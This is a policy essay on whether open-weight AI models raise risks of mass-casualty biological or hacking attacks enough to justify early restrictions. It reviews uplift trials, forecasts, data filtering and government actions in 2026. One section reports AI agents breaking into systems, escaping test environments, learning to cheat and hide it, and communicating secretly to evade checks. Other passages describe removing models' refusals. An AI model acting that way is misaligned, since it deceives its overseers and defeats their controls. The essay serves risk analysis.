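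The absence of a catastrophe so far is stronger evidence about attacks that many people have tried. If 300 criminals had each used GLM-5.3 to attempt something disastrous, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one had succeeded. It is therefore unlikely that hundreds of ordinary hackers have tried to cause a catastrophe with the model and that it makes doing so easy. But most hackers want a ransom and have no reason to try. If only three people had tried at the same odds, there would be a 97 per cent chance that none had succeeded.

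## How likely open models are to lead to a mass-casualty biological attack

Biological attacks by people outside governments are so rare that even decades of them are weak evidence about how bad one could be.

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet it killed nobody with the anthrax and botulinum toxin it tried to spread in the early 1990s. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. Most other attempts did even less harm, so the median death toll in the list that Astral Codex Ten cites is zero.

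The record is fair evidence that few people try, but we can learn little from it about how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose there had been 50 attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that killed 30 million people. There would be a 95 per cent chance that all 50 had failed, so the median death toll would be zero, even though the expected toll would be 30,000 deaths per attempt.

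Past attackers also mostly used agents that spread poorly or not at all from person to person, so their attacks could hardly have caused an epidemic. They usually failed even at this easier kind of attack, which is reassuring, but they had no AI to help them. An open model could make each attempt more likely to succeed and could also lead more people to try. Researchers have studied the first effect much more than the second.

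### What open models know about biology

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm anyone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker who couldn't build such a model but could spend a million dollars or more on computing to train it further. They trained gpt-oss until it almost never refused dangerous requests, then trained it to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser.

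OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model that also had a browser. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to what open models could do in biology, and released it.

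OpenAI's model probably added even less to what open models could already do, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training. But the finding that it was no better than o3 is only limited reassurance, because o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR.

Open models have improved a lot since then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Those closed models came out about a year after o3. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could help develop either medicines or weapons.

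The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), by the American developer Reflection AI, compares the results of 13 open models, including Reflection's new model Beam, on four SecureBio tests.

| Test | Best open model | Score | Human specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Kimi K3 | 59.3% | Median below 33% |
| Advanced research problems | Kimi K3 | 47.9% | Mean below 14% |
| Practical virology, text questions only | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
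| Laboratory work with human pathogens | Beam | 61% | Median below 31% |

All 13 models beat the specialists on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, even though the specialists answered questions matched to their own fields.

These results don't show a jump like the one open models made in hacking. GLM-5.3 is far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, but it scored lower on the virology and pathogen tests. Z.ai had given it practice at hacking, which evidently didn't carry over to biology. On the pathogen test, the five best models scored within one percentage point of each other, so the test may no longer be hard enough to tell them apart.

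Reflection concluded that Beam does not materially increase the biological risk, because other open models already provide as much relevant knowledge. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. However, increases in risk that each seem immaterial can still add up to a material one across releases.

The models differ much more in what they refuse. Muse Glimmer refused 77 per cent of a set of high-risk biology requests, Beam 65 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61 per cent, while the other ten models refused 36 per cent or less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Refusals may deter someone who asks on impulse, but a determined user can remove them. Wallace and colleagues did so without making gpt-oss less capable.

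### From good answers to laboratory work

An attacker needs laboratory skills as well as good advice. Epoch AI has argued that existing evaluations leave out the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger. Two trials published in February 2026 suggest that these obstacles matter a great deal. Both compared beginners who could use closed AI models from around mid-2025 with beginners who had only the internet.

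In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that specialists had also taken, beginners with AI beat specialists without it. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners weren't making full use of the models' abilities. One weakness is that only ten people took the written tests, each answering many questions.

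*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Seventy-seven of them could use AI models with the biological safety filters switched off, and four of these (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent).

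So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit was therefore probably small, and a fourfold benefit like the one on computer tasks is unlikely.

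The models explained routine procedures well but often got details of the harder tasks wrong. People with AI asked for materials sooner than people without it, but they didn't ask for the right ones more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier trials, most of them much smaller.

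| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Leaned towards AI, but too small to judge |
| Trial of Claude 4 models | – | Planning | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
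| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

The laboratory trial also bears on Righetti's estimate of deaths from lone attackers. Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, assumed that AI would enable an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the trial, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but the numbers were so small that the true effect could be anything from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the ability Righetti assumed, at least for beginners with eight weeks to learn.

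The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But the participants worked alone for about 156 hours, while an attacker could take a year or find a partner.

Today's open models may also help more than the closed models in the trial did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit, but hardly any of their participants had much experience.

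In a small trial with newer open models, Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that had caused a past pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined score.

Reflection called this person an outlier and concluded that neither model materially helps beginners. For a tail risk, though, an outlier matters more than the typical result, because one competent attacker may be enough. If one of ten beginners in the trial did this well, the true share of beginners who could do so might be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether Kimi K3 helped this person. A specialist graded the plans on paper, and nobody tested whether they would work.

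### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but they thought it would be 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

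Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach this level until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025. A later survey doesn't support concluding from this that the risk is now 1.5 per cent a year.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: 30 with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was still 0.3 per cent, even though o3 had already passed the test. Respondents to the first survey may have overreacted to an imagined result, or those in the second may not have taken in the real one. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised the forecast.

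Parry and colleagues also asked these people to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of beginners with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent. Specialists had underestimated how soon models would pass a difficult written test, but they overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory.

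After learning the result, 65 of the 77 gave new forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

| Scenario | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| First survey, no assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
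| The same, with strict safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |
| Second survey, before the trial result | 0.3% |
| Second survey, after the trial result | 0.2% |
| A later trial finds that AI makes beginners five times as likely to finish | 0.7% |
| A later trial finds that half of beginners finish | 1.3% |

The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Before the trial result, a quarter of the people in the second survey put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. The highest forecasts pull up the average, which must be at least 0.33 per cent and could be much higher. Someone who gave every forecaster equal weight would use the average, not the median, to calculate the expected loss.

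None of these figures is a forecast for open models alone. The second survey covered epidemics caused by accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks, whether or not AI contributed. Open models must therefore account for only part of the 0.2 per cent.

The fivefold scenario, in which the yearly risk rises from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, gives a rough idea of how much open models could add. If all the AI help in that scenario came from open models, they would be responsible for the whole increase of 0.4 percentage points. That would mean 400 more expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 120,000 more if it killed 30 million. The second figure is close to Greenblatt's estimate, so his estimate is plausible if AI becomes much more useful in the laboratory than it was in mid-2025 and the resulting epidemic is as deadly as COVID-19.

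The forecasters expect AI to become more useful only slowly. Their median prediction was that if someone repeated the trial with new models, 7 per cent of beginners with AI would finish in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions could easily be too low, given how badly the first group misjudged the pace of progress on written tests.

### Leaving biology out of the training data

The main evidence that filtering dangerous biology out of training data can work comes from Deep Ignorance, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them they removed material related to biological threats from the training data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by training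 the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Filtering resisted this more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times as large as the models in the experiments. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology it has read, and the experiments can't rule that out.

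OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of several other kinds of biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Halving the data is much weaker than removing a subject, because a model can learn most of what a set of textbooks contains from half of them. The result is therefore a reason to doubt mild filtering, but not the stricter filtering in Deep Ignorance.

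Developers may not be using the stricter kind of filtering. Reflection says it filtered harmful content out of Beam's training data, but its examples are personal information and sexual material. It describes filters tailored to particular harms as future work. Beam came first on the test of laboratory work with human pathogens.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and who placed it. This defence is especially useful against open models because it works the same way whichever model the customer used, and nobody can remove it by retraining a model.

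Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected safeguards and screening together to remove most of the risk added by AI. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median forecast was 1.25 per cent a year without the two measures and 0.4 per cent with them. But the safeguards included requiring developers to keep the most capable models closed, as well as measures against tricking models into giving dangerous answers. If an open model had the same ability, only the screening would remain, so the 0.4 per cent forecast would be too low by an unknown amount.

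The survey also assumed that all the major economies required companies by law to screen both customers and orders. American policy in 2025 was much weaker. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it put no general legal duty on companies to do so. It therefore did little to stop private buyers from going to a company that doesn't screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

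## Whether a small disaster would come before a large one

Scott Alexander's case for waiting depends on someone carrying out a small AI-assisted attack before a very large one becomes possible. He concedes that this might not happen if attacks are rare and AI improves fast. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how rare attacks would have to be and how fast AI would have to improve.

### The chance of getting no warning

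The period that matters starts when AI makes attacks twice as effective and ends when it makes them 1,000 times as effective, which is about nine doublings. It lasts three years if effectiveness doubles every four months and nine months if it doubles every month.

If attacks that people recognise as AI-assisted happen at random, at a steady average rate, the chance that none happens in a given period is e^(−rate × time). For example, at an average of one attack every two years, the chance of none in three years is e^(−0.5 × 3), or about 22 per cent.

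| | One recognised attack every two years | Two recognised attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness doubles every four months | 22% | 0.25% |
| Effectiveness doubles every month | 69% | 22% |

These figures are illustrative, but the lower rate has some basis in history. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) counts 19 chemical or biological attacks that killed or injured someone between 1968 and June 2006, or about one every two years. The database it uses includes few domestic attacks from before 1998, so the true rate was probably higher. But only attacks that use AI can provide this kind of warning, and some future attacks won't use it.

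The speed of improvement is harder to estimate. In April 2026, AISI found that frontier models' hacking abilities were doubling every four months, but this was based on test results, not damage. There is no similar trend for how much AI helps a bioterrorist. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the benefit was too small to detect, so the first doubling may not have happened yet. Doubling every month would be very fast, about 4,000-fold in a year, but the table includes it because AI research may speed up a lot and because one new model can contain several doublings' worth of progress.

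For hacking, a small disaster would almost certainly come before a large one. Even if recognised serious attacks averaged only one a month, the chance of none in nine months would be about one in 8,000, and newspapers have already reported several AI-assisted break-ins. The table is therefore mainly relevant to biological and chemical attacks.

Foiled plots can also serve as warnings. If the police catch two AI-assisted plotters for every one who carries out an attack, and tell the public how the plotters used AI, the rate of warnings triples. For the worst case in the table, this lowers the chance of no warning from 69 to 32 per cent.

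### If AI makes attacks more frequent

Alexander replies to the objection by predicting that AI will make attacks more common as well as more deadly. This is a good reply if he is right about frequency. If attacks start at one every two years and become twice as frequent each time their effectiveness grows eightfold, they will be eight times as frequent by the end of the period. That increase would lower the chance of no warning from 22 to 0.6 per cent if effectiveness doubles every four months, and from 69 to 28 per cent if it doubles every month.

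However, most of the additional attacks come late. In this version of the model, 57 per cent of the expected attacks fall in the last third of the period, when AI is already making attacks more than 100 times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person without AI would by then kill more than 100. With monthly doublings, the chance that no recognised attack happens before that point is 58 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if the rate stays constant. People would probably still get a warning before the thousandfold stage, but that warning might itself be a serious disaster.

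Terrorist attempts may also succeed more often without becoming more frequent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the severity of a success. It examines how an increase in wars that don't pit great powers against each other would affect each of these, partly by spreading AI abilities to terrorists. It finds that a higher success rate is likely, but that a rise in attempts or severity is less certain. The reverse would be better for Alexander's purposes, because attempts provide the warnings and successful ones cause the damage. CSIS expects terrorists to use AI heavily for recruitment, which could lead to more attempts, but most recruits would probably use guns and bombs, as terrorists do now.

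More attacks also mean more chances of a catastrophe. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used three statistical models to estimate the chance of at least one attack in the following decade as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001. The estimate depends heavily on how many deadly attacks the world has each year.

| Deadly attacks a year | Chance of at least one attack that large in ten years |
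|---|---|
| About 400 | 4–12% |
| About 2,000 | 19–46% |
| About 10,000 | 64–94% |

At any of these rates, thousands of smaller attacks would come before a large one. The forecasts assume that nobody learns enough from the smaller attacks to change the pattern, while Alexander assumes that governments will. A rise in attacks would therefore make people safer only if he is right about how governments respond.

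### Attacks in which nobody notices the AI

An AI-assisted attack can warn people about AI only if people learn that the attacker used it. If there are two such attacks a year but investigators recognise the AI's role in only one of every four, the public gets one warning every two years on average. The chance of three years passing without a warning is then 22 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if investigators recognised the AI's role in every attack.

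In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the researcher Antonia Juelich describes her interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her that the group had used AI since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons, study why attacks had failed and learn to arm drones.

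Boko Haram used the major companies' AI systems, whose developers could in principle see the conversations, but Juelich was still working out what had happened more than two years after the group started using them. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, outsiders could have learned how it used the model only from defectors and captured machines.

The Boko Haram case supports Alexander's idea that AI will make attackers more effective gradually. Juelich stresses that each use, such as learning to jump a motorcycle over a defensive trench, can look harmless by itself. But nobody saw a doubling in effectiveness and became alarmed. The group was already killing many people, so it would be hard to tell from the death toll how much AI had added.

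Deaths in attacks publicly known to have involved AI haven't caused a panic either. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, keeps a list of attacks and plots in which somebody used AI for operational help. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo* reports that the list has more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. That is far more than the two deaths Alexander thought would be enough to make the government "ban everything".

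His example was an anthrax mailing, though, which would frighten people more than another bombing. The 70 deaths are also spread over many incidents, and some or all of those people might have died without AI. But the same doubt will apply to most early cases, because when AI has only doubled an attacker's effectiveness, half of the deaths would have happened anyway and nobody can tell which ones.

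Open models have so far played little documented part in terrorism. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism's October study found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley, still worries about open models that people have modified to remove their refusals. He thinks the feared loss of control has in a sense already happened and "no one's noticed yet".

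A government could also make the opposite mistake and wrongly believe that an open model had helped with an attack. It might then ban such models just as quickly. Alexander's argument requires only that the government be frightened, so a false alarm might be enough. But it would be unwise to rely on one, and investigators could discover the mistake before any ban took effect.

### Many attackers on the same day

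The calculation above treats attacks as independent, but real attacks are not. Clauset and colleagues found that severe attacks were correlated over time, and Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that statisticians who discussed Clauset and Woodard's paper questioned its assumption of independence. Clustering makes long quiet periods more likely. If two attacks a year come as groups of four, once every two years on average, the chance of nine months without any is 69 per cent rather than 22 per cent.

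Open release could cause this kind of bunching because it gives everybody the same model on the same day. Suppose ten groups start planning an attack when a model comes out, and each is ready at a random time between two and four months later. On average, the first attack comes about five days after the two-month mark, and five of the other nine follow within 30 days. If the groups instead became ready at random times over three years, the average wait between the first and second attacks would be more than three months, which would give a government time to learn something from the first.

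A ban after the first attack could not take the model away from the other nine groups. The police would have only days or weeks to find them.

Unskilled attackers have to wait for someone else to publish a copy of a new model with its refusals removed. Enter.co reports that this took more than 24 days on average in 2024 but now takes less than three. In one case, an altered copy of an Alibaba model appeared 24 hours after the original. An unskilled attacker can therefore start almost as soon as a skilled one.

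A burst of attacks can fit the gradual-arrival argument. If a new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, many attackers trying it at once will produce a cluster of small disasters, which would be harder to ignore than a single case. The danger comes from a release that skips intermediate levels of capability. Open models went from building no full exploits on ExploitBench to dozens in about a month, between the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If a biology model ever improved that abruptly, there might be no intermediate version for anyone to misuse first.

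So far, the clustering of misuse soon after a model's release is mostly theoretical. Altered copies appear within days of a release, but counts of ransomware victims didn't clearly jump after GLM-5.3 came out. Most criminals evidently don't try a new model immediately. A terrorist group that had been waiting for a particular ability might, but counts of ransomware victims wouldn't show this.

### How big the first big attack might be

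In October 2026 four researchers, including Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, tried to describe the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack in advance. Their Belfer Center paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper explained some of the group's expectations in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

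A major attack here means one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He says well-protected closed models, though imperfect, are very secure against consistent misuse. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones, and thinks one might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less public research on them and no major incident to learn from.

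The prediction about the source would be wrong only if the attackers used a well-protected closed model or if AI turned out to have had little to do with the attack, so it doesn't distinguish between the risk from open models and the risk from careless companies. The time frame is loose too, and Casper admits that it is hard to say a particular event is a few months away. But the threshold is useful for testing Alexander's premise. A hack that does $1.1 billion in damage or an attack that injures 60 people would be major by this definition and would also be the kind of foreshock he expects. His premise fails if the first attack above the threshold exceeds it by a factor of 100.

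Past attacks give some idea of how often a small disaster would come before a large one. Clauset and colleagues studied 10,878 attacks that killed or injured at least one person and found that the sizes of the larger ones follow a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the size of an attack by ten always divides its frequency by the same number, which is about 30 for attacks of all kinds. On this pattern, only about one in 900 attacks that kill or injure at least 50 people would kill or injure at least 5,000, so smaller disasters would almost always come first.

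Chemical and biological attacks that are ten times as harmful are only about three times as rare, which makes the chance about one in ten. The largest attacks therefore account for most of the expected casualties. The 19 attacks in the database killed or injured an average of 274 people. Without the largest, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the average is 11.

With so few attacks, these estimates are very rough. The one-in-ten figure could easily be one in four or one in 25, and Clauset and his colleagues note that the recorded number of casualties in Tokyo is too high. Most of those casualties were injuries, not deaths. Still, small attacks come before large ones much less reliably when the weapon is chemical or biological.

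The September 11 attacks show how far one event can exceed everything before it. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as any earlier attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard used. The next deadliest of the database's 13,274 attacks, a truck bombing in Iraq six years later, killed about 500.

Clauset and Woodard put the chance of at least one terrorist attack as large as September 11 between 1968 and 2007 at 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the statistical model, so they do not consider it an outlier. They got similar results from data that stopped in 1998. Someone with the right statistics could therefore have known before 2001 that such an attack was a real possibility, although no single earlier attack would have suggested it.

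*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* compares this to the study of earthquakes.

Seismologists learn about rare large earthquakes from common small ones because the same physical process produces both. The 2009 paper suggests that a power law allows something similar for terrorism. If so, we can use small attacks to estimate how likely a large one is, but not when it will come. This works only if one process produces attacks of every size. That may be true of bombs, but a virus that spreads by itself works differently from a letter full of anthrax, so we would learn little about the risk of a virus attack from even a long record of anthrax letters.

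Clauset and Woodard add that chemical and biological attacks have been so rare that their heavy tail added little to the chance of a very large attack. Explosives contributed the most. AI could change this by making chemical and biological attacks more common. If their tail stayed as heavy as it has been, each additional attack would bring a substantial chance of a disaster far larger than any before it.

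### Estimating a disaster that nobody has seen

An estimate based only on past attacks leaves out kinds of attack that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future dangers only by past experience. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined yet.

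The analysis starts from a simple model that insurers use, the compound Poisson process. In this model, catastrophes happen at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss drawn at random from a range of possible losses.

In the basic form of this model, past attacks don't affect later ones, so ten years of small attacks change neither the chance of an attack tomorrow nor its likely size. A small disaster usually comes before a large one, but only because small ones are more common. A small disaster makes people safer only if they respond in ways that reduce the rate or size of later attacks.

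Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to get some of the benefit of a warning without waiting for a disaster. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The teams would then repeat the process. The US government already does something like this for terrorism. It once asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

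The details of a written scenario can also make people less afraid. A general fear that AI will help someone start a pandemic is hard to argue with, but anyone who writes out a scenario has to explain where the attacker gets the materials and why nobody notices. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to make people assign lower probabilities to implausible stories.

The resulting numbers would still be judgements. Greenblatt's and Righetti's estimates of the death toll from an imagined epidemic differed by a factor of twelve, and underwriters might do no better on an event with no claims history. A scenario also lacks the emotional force of a real attack, and Alexander doubts that governments act on anything less. But insurers, hospitals and AI developers don't need that kind of fright, and a cost estimate may be enough to make them prepare.

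### An AI that hides what it is doing

With human attackers, the number of recognised attacks depends on how many people try and how many get caught. An AI system capable enough to plan a takeover could keep that number at zero by delaying any attack. The formula then gives a 100 per cent chance of no warning, however slowly AI improves. This is why Alexander thinks waiting for a warning makes no sense for takeover.

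Less capable AI systems might be caught misbehaving first, because an AI that is willing to break rules but bad at hiding it would cause visible incidents. There have been many such incidents in 2026. The Harvard Gazette reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia.

The evidence about open models is thinner. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprint of a WIRED article, mentions that independent security researchers had also found agents escaping from test environments, in a case involving Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. This one case shows that the behaviour isn't limited to closed models, but not how common it is among open ones or whether an open model would try to hide it.

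An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that people have read too much into these incidents. It points out that every prominent case occurred in tests meant to push models to their limits, and compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

Anyone who downloads an open model can leave its safeguards off, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, so this point holds better for closed products than for open models.

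The essay's explanation of the agents' behaviour is also a reason to expect concealment. During training, undetected cheating earned a reward, so the agents learned both to cheat and to cover it up. They later communicated secretly through message boards. An AI doesn't need intentions of its own to behave this way. If developers reward whatever their checks fail to catch, they will tend to get models that are good at evading those checks, and visible incidents could become rarer while the problem gets worse.

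Investigators would also lose some of their usual clues. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, explains that analysts normally trace hackers through their contacts and guess their aims from their ideology or motives. An AI acting alone has no human associates, and its aims come from training that outsiders may not be able to see. Human campaigns take weeks or months, but an AI agent could gather the resources it needs in hours. Knowing which developer made the model helps at first, but with an open model it leads only to the company that published the weights, not to whoever changed the model or is running it.

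The paper adds that current systems have not fully shown the abilities this would take, although the gap is closing fast. For now, a misbehaving AI is likely to make mistakes that people can see. But those mistakes may not alert people to the danger, because people may miss what they mean, as some of OpenAI's staff did before the break-in at Hugging Face, or disagree about whether they have an ordinary explanation. Some people took the break-in as a sign of worse to come, while the Breakthrough writers blamed training and poor containment.

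## What governments could still do after a first disaster

If a small AI-assisted disaster comes first and the public notices it, Alexander's argument still requires a government to restrict the right models before they become much more dangerous. A ban can stop the next release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The remaining danger therefore depends on how much harm the best public model can do on the day the ban takes effect, which may be long after the disaster.

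### What a delay costs

Suppose the first frightening attack comes when open models make attacks twice as effective, and a ban follows 12 months later. If this multiplier doubles every four months, it doubles three more times before the ban, so the public keeps models that make attacks 2 × 2³ = 16 times as effective. If it doubles every month, the multiplier reaches 2 × 2¹², or about 8,000.

| Time from warning to ban | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
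|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| Three months | 3.4 times | 16 times |
| Six months | 5.7 times | 128 times |
| Twelve months | 16 times | About 8,000 times |

Suppose five people a year attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI. If models multiply that chance by 16, there is a 0.8 per cent chance each year that at least one attacker succeeds. If models multiply it by 8,000, at least one attacker will almost certainly succeed in the first year. A 12-month delay in government action is therefore tolerable in the first case but disastrous in the second.

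The delay also includes the time it takes to learn that AI was involved. Conversations between the ransomware gang Aur0ra and its AI agent became public 20 weeks after they began. If effectiveness doubled every month, it would grow about 24-fold in 20 weeks, before anybody had started drafting a ban.

In practice, open-weight models improve in steps, whenever a developer releases a new one. If a ban takes effect even a week after a big release, the new model stays in circulation for good. A crude, temporary stop to releases in the first few days after a disaster could therefore prevent more harm than a carefully written law a year later.

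A reasonable guess is that a government would need 12 months to ban open releases through a normal rule, since the ban would have to bind many developers. An emergency order could be quicker. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models three days after their release, but it only had to send a letter to one company. The same department said in May 2025 that it was abandoning the Biden administration's export rules for AI chips and models, and didn't formally rescind them until November 2026.

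### What Washington did in 2026

The June letter to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but didn't explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable's safeguards. The researchers had used the model to find some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

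Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the open-weight developer Moonshot, and that every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had a motive to play the problem down because it wanted its products back on sale, but it named the models, and other people can repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, the government cut off a closed model over something a rival's weaker model could already do.

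The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Such a filter works only for a closed model.

The government also pressured OpenAI, which agreed in late June to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a few organisations that officials had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model.

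Chinese open models got a lot of attention but no comparable restriction. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of such models. They backed off after an outcry from the technology industry and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays reporting by the New York Times. The government had backed down at least once before. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* reports that officials who feared the rules would slow innovation got them dropped. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted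 any Chinese open-weight developer for copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

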